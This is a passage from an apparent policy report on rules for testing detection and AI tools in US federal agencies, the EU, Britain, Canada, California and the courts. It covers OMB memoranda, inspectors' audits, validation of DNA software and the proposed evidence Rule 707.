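Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but OMB sets no maximum size or length. The agency should still apply the practices where it can and let people opt out when possible. The exemption makes sense for a silent trial but is harder to defend when officers act on the alerts, because a false alarm harms the person stopped as much during a pilot as after it.

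The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool. The officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

The easiest way for an agency to avoid the stricter rules is to decide that its tool is not high-impact. If the use is on OMB's list, an official must document that decision and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Much depends on the words "principal basis", since an agency can argue that a person makes the decision and the tool only informs it. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security uses human review in this way to keep tools out of the stricter category. Froude works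 for the advocacy group Democracy Forward but wrote in a personal capacity.

OMB partly anticipated the argument when it wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The passport officers' errors on candidate faces are a good reason to hold agencies to that standard. But officials still read the category narrowly. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, however, includes pre-employment screening.

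### What the 2024 memorandum required

M-25-22 replaced *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a six-month-old memorandum in which Young (2024), then OMB's director, gave agencies similar rights to test with their own data. The newer text is slightly firmer because Young wanted agencies to withhold test data from the vendor "to the extent practicable", and OMB dropped that qualification.

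Under the 2024 rules, a contract could not prohibit an agency from disclosing its test results, but the 2025 rules protect only internal disclosure. A contract may therefore stop a federal agency that finds a detector useless from warning a city police force. OMB also ordered a shared online collection of purchasing advice and resources, but only executive-branch agencies can use it.

For biometrics, Young's 2024 memo directed agencies to have vendors enter NIST's face recognition evaluation where practicable, and then to test the working system in conditions close to real use. The system should have an adjustable threshold and keep detailed logs. For AI in general, Young wanted vendors to report serious malfunctions within 72 hours, or within a time that suited their severity. The main text of M-25-22 contains none of these terms, though in it OMB promises a separate "playbook" on biometrics.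 Even in 2024, Young asked only that systems be "sufficiently accurate" across groups and gave no numerical standard.

### The memorandum on unbiased AI

In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. According to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), vendors can meet this requirement largely with their own paperwork. They supply summary documents called model, system or data cards, which often include scores from tests the vendor ran. Hickok objects that AI companies develop many of these tests themselves and can tune their products to do well on them. PIGuard's inflated benchmark score is one example of this problem.

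Hickok also criticises requiring agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most leading model developers already had government contracts. Complaints about a model's output usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long pressed OMB for stricter rules. The criticism of self-evaluation is sound, but it also applies to the older memorandum, M-25-22. Hickok credits that memorandum with requiring independent evaluation, but it too lets vendors run tests under supervision. M-26-04 adds to M-25-22, so agencies signing new contracts for language models presumably still have to secure the right to test the models.

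*GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office considered OMB's guidance unclear on how to evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information. Agencies may get more help from the General Services Administration's contract clause for AI. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration issued the final clause around the end of September 2026.

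### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

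Other agencies were behind. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had posted no update. Waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies found it easier to reclassify their tools. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools. Those changes may well be correct, since a writing assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision.

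Homeland Security's changes are more worrying because they involve checking people's identities. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the update the department posted in July, three months late. The border agency had downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had entered earlier. The department also downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, but explained that officers use it as an advanced search function and do not base decisions mainly on it.

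The department's most disputed tool is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph people and match them against government records. Agents began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. OMB had given agencies a year to document the minimum practices, so agents could use the app for eleven months before anyone had to produce a record of testing. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

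Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, have checked the records behind such inventories. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined eight AI uses that inspectors picked because they seemed likely to be high-impact. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had not performed or documented the required review for them. Of its 82 AI uses in operation, 73 had started without the security authorisation that departmental rules require. The inspectors blamed a decision to put adoption ahead of controls. USDA had written that limited money and staff made the rules hard to carry out and increased the risk of "improper deployments".

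The IRS had similar gaps. Its inspector general reviewed five high-impact tools that help choose which tax returns to examine. Two had no impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

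Both samples were small, and the Agriculture inspectors chose theirs deliberately, so the results do not show how common the failures are across government. The inspectors also looked for documents and did not test the tools, so a department with perfect records could still have a poor detector.

### How New York's courts manage without evidence

New York's courts have detailed rules on AI but almost no measurements to go with them. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the court system's rules, bar association reports, ethics opinions and training materials. Williams works for one of the state's appellate courts and the University at Buffalo. The rules mostly concern generative AI that drafts legal documents. Under them, lawyers should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and check its output in proportion to the risk. To do this, they need to know how often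 the tool fails at each task, but the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

Institutions have filled the gap by prescribing training, written policies, private pilots and human review. They also advise lawyers to consult specialists, who have no better evidence. The courts' technology division approves products, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular legal task.

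Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed documents containing invented material anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to attend training. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task required. Some errors also can't be found by checking the draft alone. For example, looking up suspicious citations won't reveal that the draft omits an important precedent, which a reader could discover only by redoing the research.

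Measuring the reliability of these tools is left to people poorly equipped to do it. Advisers tell legal aid offices to measure error rates themselves, and at least one judge improvised reliability experiments during a case. People without a lawyer may have to certify their filings on the same terms as lawyers.

Williams read documents and did not observe courts and law firms, so some may do more than the rules require. Williams also warns that small local tests help one office only briefly if nobody records or shares them, and the next office has to start again. Agencies can avoid this by pooling their results, as the licensing offices could.

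### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and several involve detection tools, including those that identify people at a distance by their faces, detect lies for police or migration authorities, assess the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, and monitor students for cheating during tests.

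A deepfake detector that police use to decide whether a video is authentic would probably count as high-risk. A text detector that a teacher runs on homework is harder to classify, because the entry on cheating refers to behaviour during tests. The biometric entry excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against measures and thresholds the providers set in advance. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own compliance. A biometric system needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has followed recognised European standards.

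A European buyer should therefore treat the declared accuracy as a vendor's figure and ask for the raw counts behind it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Britain and Canada

The strictest testing rule here comes from forensics. The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had legal force in England and Wales since October 2023. For the forensic activities it covers, a laboratory or police unit must validate its method before using it in casework. It must write down what the users of the results need, set acceptance criteria and test the method against them. A unit that adopts a method from elsewhere must show that the method works when the unit itself uses it, which is similar to PCAST's validity as applied.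 Many activities also require accreditation by an outside body.

The code lets each unit set its own acceptable error rate, because a suitable limit depends on the use. It covers only forensic work, so it does not apply to a college's text detector or a stadium's weapons scanner.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies more widely but requires less. Central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. Outsiders can learn from a record that the tool exists, what it does and who is responsible for it. A department can meet this disclosure rule by describing a tool accurately, even if it hasn't tested the tool well.

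Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels. Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for bias. At every level except the lowest, it must also obtain a peer review from qualified experts and publish the review or a plain-language summary. The experts may come from a university, another public body or a contractor. These rules give outsiders more information than the US federal rules do. But a peer reviewer might examine only the design and the documents, so a buyer elsewhere should check whether the reviewer saw any error rates.

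### California

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about outside assessment of AI. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 concerns private organisations that verify the safety of AI. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state approve these organisations and given developers they certified some protection in lawsuits.

A registry should make it easier for a city to find auditors and check their backgrounds. But a listed auditor can still run a weak test, and a city that wants to buy a weapons scanner still has to decide what the auditor should measure.

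### The case against strict testing rules

OMB argues that bureaucratic requirements keep useful tools from the public, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. Delaying a useful tool does cause harm. In the licensing office's live trial, the detector raised the share of planted fakes that clerks caught by 25 percentage points. If 200 fakes arrive in a year, the detector would stop about 50 more of them, so a six-month delay would let through about 25 that it would have stopped. But the office knows this only because it ran the trial. A similar delay for testing would have kept Thailand from buying hundreds of useless bomb detectors.

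Strict rules may also shut out small vendors. A test on 3,000 genuine items costs about the same for a company with five customers as for one with 5,000, but the larger company can spread the cost across more customers. If small vendors drop out, agencies have fewer products to choose from and less power to negotiate. In its 2025 purchasing rules, OMB encourages agencies to look for new entrants, and Young had wanted to lower barriers for small businesses.

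The burden on small vendors depends on who pays for the test. Requiring each vendor to commission a laboratory report favours rich companies. Entry to NIST's face recognition evaluation is free, and an agency that tests several products on its own photos need not charge the vendors. The public then pays for the testing, but it also pays when an agency buys a bad tool.

Hickok answers that worries about burdensome documents should not come before people's rights and safety. More than 20 public purchasing professionals whom Hickok interviewed agreed that AI needs robust, independent evaluation. Their support deserves some weight because they would do much of the extra work, though they would not bear the vendors' costs. Federal agencies have also had plenty of time to prepare. A policy analyst told FedScoop that the agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

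Much of the work that current rules require is documentation, which agencies can complete without learning how often a tool is wrong. For a detector, a rule could require the raw counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from one test on the agency's own items, at the threshold it will use. That record would be shorter than an impact assessment, and the official who signs it would learn more from it. For low-risk uses, an agency could start with a test of 100 items.

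### The rules compared

| Rules | Test before use? | By someone independent? | Against a stated standard? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Yes for high-impact AI, apart from pilots and waivers | A colleague outside the project reviews the assessment; the vendor may run tests | No error limits | No, only lists of uses and summaries of waivers |
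| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, by the provider | Usually not; an outside assessor for some biometric systems | The provider sets its own thresholds | Buyers receive the declared accuracy |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code, England and Wales | Yes, for the forensic activities it covers | Outside accreditation for many activities | The unit sets criteria to suit the use | No general duty to publish |
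| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No | No | No | A description of the tool |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for bias | Peer review above the lowest impact level | No error limits | The peer review or a summary |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not a purchasing rule | Supports a market of outside assessors | Left to the city that buys | Left to the city that buys |
| New York courts, rules on AI | Security approval of products for court staff; users check each output | No | No error limits | No error rates to publish |

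## When a tool's output is used as evidence in court

Purchasing rules mostly let an agency decide how much error it will accept, but the agency no longer decides alone when a prosecutor uses the tool's output to help convict someone. The defendant's lawyer can ask how often the tool is wrong, what it did in this case and who has checked it, and a judge can keep the result from the jury if the answers are poor. The defense must therefore be able to test the tool.

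### The reliability standard in American courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert witness in a US federal court must show that each of four things is more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts used to leave doubts on these points to the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore added the "more likely than not" test to the rule's text.

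Judges interpret the rule using *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Under *Daubert*, they may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A method does not have to do well on every factor, so a judge may admit one with an unknown error rate. Some state courts follow *Daubert*, while others still ask mainly whether the field accepts the method.

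### What DNA software calculates

Probabilistic genotyping software is used to assess whether a particular person contributed to a mixture of DNA. American prosecutors have used it since 2009. The two leading programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's makers said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026).

An analyst gives the software the crime-scene sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

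likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA findings if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same findings if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a bloodstain comes from one person. At one marker, it shows a type that the suspect has and that 1 in 20 unrelated people also have. If the suspect left the stain, the probability that the laboratory would find that type was 1. If a stranger left it, the probability was 1 in 20, or 0.05. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Three independent markers like this give a combined ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000.

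DNA mixtures are harder to interpret than samples from one person because the contributors' DNA types overlap and faint ones may not show up at all. The software has to estimate how probable the data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, and how probable if the suspect had not. If it estimates these probabilities at 0.3 and 0.1, the likelihood ratio is only 3. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

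The odds that the suspect left the DNA depend on the other evidence as well as the ratio, much as a detector's precision depends on the base rate. A ratio of 8,000 therefore does not mean that the odds are 8,000 to 1. Suppose the suspect is one of 80,001 people who could have left the stain, and nothing else points to any of them. The odds are 1 to 80,000 before the DNA result and 1 to 10 after it, a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the possibilities to the suspect and ten others, the odds after the DNA result would be 800 to 1.

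### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program for these calculations, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). A state commission approved it, and the laboratory began using it on criminal cases in 2011. The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 cases over about the next five years, while defence lawyers asked without success to see its source code.

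In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in one case, on condition that the defence keep it secret. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the DNA data from certain samples before the program calculated its result. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence in that case. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the secrecy order at the request of ProPublica, which published the code.

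The laboratory had stopped using FST on new cases at the start of 2017 and replaced it with STRmix. It described the change as a move to newer technology and defended its earlier results.

Reading the code showed that the function existed, but finding out whether it mattered required a test. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams, examined 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function affected 104 samples (24%) and tended to make people who had not contributed look more like contributors. A defence lawyer with only the laboratory's validation results could not have learned this.

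### Five validation reports and one standard

Before a laboratory uses such software on cases, it has to run its own tests of the software. One aim is to establish the range of samples on which the laboratory has shown the software works, for example mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. Judges sometimes enforce that range. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, in which courts excluded results because the samples fell outside it.

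The reliability of the range depends on the tests behind it. Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports on STRmix from a public repository run by the association of crime laboratory directors. Two came from New York City's laboratory, and one each came from laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida.

The researchers compared the five reports with ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, although the tests fell well short of the standard's aims.

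| What the standard asks for | What laboratories did | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that "address" accuracy and, as a separate item, an evaluation of what users enter | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors | How often results are wrong when analysts have to estimate that number |
| Samples that represent the laboratory's casework | None stated what range of casework it meant to cover; Palm Beach and New York did not specifically test relatives | Mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are more likely to implicate the wrong person |
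| "Sufficient" studies | Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs agree | Whether repeated runs agree on other kinds of mixture |
| Tests that determine the software's limitations | None used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample | Which samples the laboratory should refuse to analyse |

Errors in the number of contributors show why the first row matters. In New York's second report, analysts underestimated this number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software's results then wrongly suggested that several contributors were not in the mixture. A laboratory that supplies the correct number in its tests will miss these errors, which its analysts can still make in casework. New York's report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but nobody tested this.

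Damaged DNA is common at crime scenes but received little attention. In its first study, the New York laboratory artificially degraded one sample from one person, then checked only whether the software still matched it to that person. The experiment could not show whether damage makes the software more likely to implicate someone else.

The reports also lacked a pass mark. Maryland found that the software had false positive rates of up to 1.3% and missed up to 16% of true contributors. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what rates it would accept. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". In its second, the laboratory decided to treat likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. That protects people from weak false results, but a false ratio of 8,000 would still reach the jury.

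It is not always clear who did the testing. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. The standard does not forbid this, but the people who made choices during the test may not have been the analysts who would later use the software.

Jin and colleagues read reports and did not rerun STRmix, so their findings don't show that it gave a wrong answer in any criminal case. They interpreted the standard as generously as its wording allowed, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the laboratories. Only Maryland's laboratory claimed in its report to comply with the standard, and three of the other reports were finished before the standard existed. Since 91 laboratories use STRmix, there should be around 100 such reports, so the five may not be typical. Two of the researchers, Adams and Dan Krane,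 often testify as experts in cases involving this software.

The finding about the standard is stronger than the finding about laboratories in general, because a few weak reports that comply with the standard are enough to show that compliance guarantees little. Judges still rely on compliance. In *US v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting its results. An agency that buys a detector "validated to" some standard should check whether the standard sets a minimum number of items, limits errors, or requires a statement of when the tool should not be used.

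### Source code and testing

Vendors often refuse to show their source code because it is a trade secret. They also argue that validation studies already show whether the program works. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case, TrueAllele's developer objected that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. In 2021 the appeals court still ordered the developer to give the defence access, with an order protecting the code's secrecy.

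Defence lawyers reply that they should not have to rely on the vendor's own tests to find its mistakes. A code reviewer can search for particular problems, such as a formula that differs from the published one or an undisclosed step, without reading every line. Code review can also find faults that tests are likely to miss. If a fault affects one sample in 10,000, a test of 1,000 samples has about a 90% chance of missing it.

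A reviewer cannot tell from a DNA analysis program's code how often a laboratory gets a four-person mixture wrong, or how often its analysts miscount the contributors. These error rates depend on the samples and the staff as well as the program, so someone has to measure them. A program can also follow its published formula perfectly even when that formula describes damaged DNA poorly.

Source code reveals less about detectors based on machine learning, because whether they flag an image depends in large part on millions of numbers set during training. The defence's expert would learn more from running the trained model on new images and from a description of the training data. Liu found the overlap between PIGuard's training data and a public benchmark only because the developers had published the data.

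A detector may also depend on another company's model. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness at a hearing on 29 January 2026 asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code if a product built on ChatGPT produced the evidence. A vendor cannot promise access to code it does not own. Before signing the contract, the agency should find out whether the product relies on another company's model, and at least obtain the right for the defence's expert to run the product.

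### Proposed Rule 707

DNA results usually reach the jury through an analyst who testifies as an expert, so Rule 702 applies to that testimony. The rule does not clearly apply when a witness only presents a machine's output. For example, a police officer might run face recognition software and testify to the match without knowing how the software works or how often it is wrong.

The federal committee on evidence rules began studying AI in 2023. In November 2024 it agreed to draft a rule on AI evidence (Law360, *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, 2024), and in August 2025 it published a draft Rule 707 for comment. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the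 output of simple scientific instruments.

The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover an email or an ordinary phone record. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the draft would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that the draft would allow AI output into evidence without any expert to cross-examine. At a hearing on 15 January, a witness objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

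The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707. In its view, parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and judges already have the powers they need. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. Their representative gave the example of software that copies a phone's contents. A plain copy may need no expert, but if an AI tool analyzes the messages and infers who is close to whom, its output is an opinion.

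The defenders have the stronger argument here. If the department is right that such evidence is rare, the rule would place little burden on prosecutors. Defining what the rule covers is harder, because ordinary software increasingly contains some AI, and lawyers could spend days arguing over whether the rule applies.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Its members preferred a new version that covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof. The accompanying draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The committee agreed that this version would need a second round of public comment but chose to consult specialists first. It therefore asked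 its parent body, which met on 3 and 4 June, to take no action on the rule.

The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. No final decision has been reported. Even if the rule is revived, it is years away from taking effect. In May, Furman said that a companion rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. The committee published neither rule.

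Under that companion, draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls a recording fake would first have to produce evidence that AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. A detector's flag is obvious evidence to offer at the first step, and the judge would need the detector's error rates on similar recordings to decide how much weight to give it. Few federal judges have faced a deepfake challenge so far; 15 of 931 reported one in a survey.

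Proposals elsewhere rely more on disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that an Ontario committee has proposed that parties in civil cases disclose the AI system behind their evidence, how its developers trained it and what prompts they used. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council wants experts in civil cases to declare any AI use that shapes the substance of their reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI For Preparing* (2026). The other side can use these disclosures to work out what to test, but they do not ensure that anyone has tested the AI system.

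### The police pause in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have had the same problem with generative AI. In June 2026 Alex Murray, who heads the national policing centre Police.AI, said that forces should stop using it to prepare documents for court until they had adequate controls. His unit had found forces using commercial products to turn police documents into court files, according to EFE's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026). Murray wanted accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements and Told to*. He still supports other police uses of AI, such as searching CCTV footage.

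In one known error, West Midlands Police were preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football supporters when Microsoft's Copilot described disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* also describes a Derbyshire detective who is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to create evidential material. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. Nobody has been charged, and the allegation concerns deliberate misuse, which a more accurate chatbot would not prevent.

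Police forces already tell officers to check everything Copilot produces. Thorne points out that a proper check means comparing each claim with the original evidence, which uses up some of the time the software saves. Asking the chatbot how it reached an answer is no substitute, because it may generate a new explanation instead of reporting what happened. Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national launch planned for 2027. Those pilots should measure how many errors remain after officers check the drafts and how long the checking takes.

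Connecticut's chief prosecutor imposed a similar moratorium on AI-written crime reports so that police could test the software first. In *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*, Mahony describes a Utah case in which a body camera picked up a film playing in the background, and the software wrote that an officer had "turned into a frog". Any reader would catch that mistake, but a wrong street name or a missing "not" is much easier to overlook. The defence can trace such an error only if the police have kept the recording and the first draft. Connecticut's public defenders had proposed a law requiring police to keep every draft.

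### The file to hand over

An agency should assume that any flag could end up in court and prepare the file before the first case. The draft note to Rule 707 is a useful guide even if the rule never takes effect. It tells judges to consider whether anyone validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. The file should contain:

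- The validation report, with the plan, the pass mark, the raw counts and any failed tests. It should state which kinds of material the test covered, so that the defence can compare them with the item in the case.
- The exact software version that produced the result, and evidence that the validation covers that version.
- The settings, including the threshold and anything that staff entered or chose. For DNA software this includes the estimated number of contributors and the reason for it.
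- The logs for the case, with the original item, the complete output, every rerun and the name of each person who reviewed the result. If a face search returned five candidates, the file should contain all five, because one of the other four may be the culprit. For software that writes text, the logs should include the prompts and drafts.
- The known limits, such as conditions nobody tested, groups of people for whom errors are more common, and faults that the vendor or other customers have reported.

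A court can restrict who sees personal data or sensitive details, so the agency need not leave them out of the file.

The agency can check the file by giving it to a competent outsider, along with access to the tool, and asking them to reproduce the result. If the outsider gets a different likelihood ratio or list of faces, the agency needs to find out why before a prosecutor relies on the original result.
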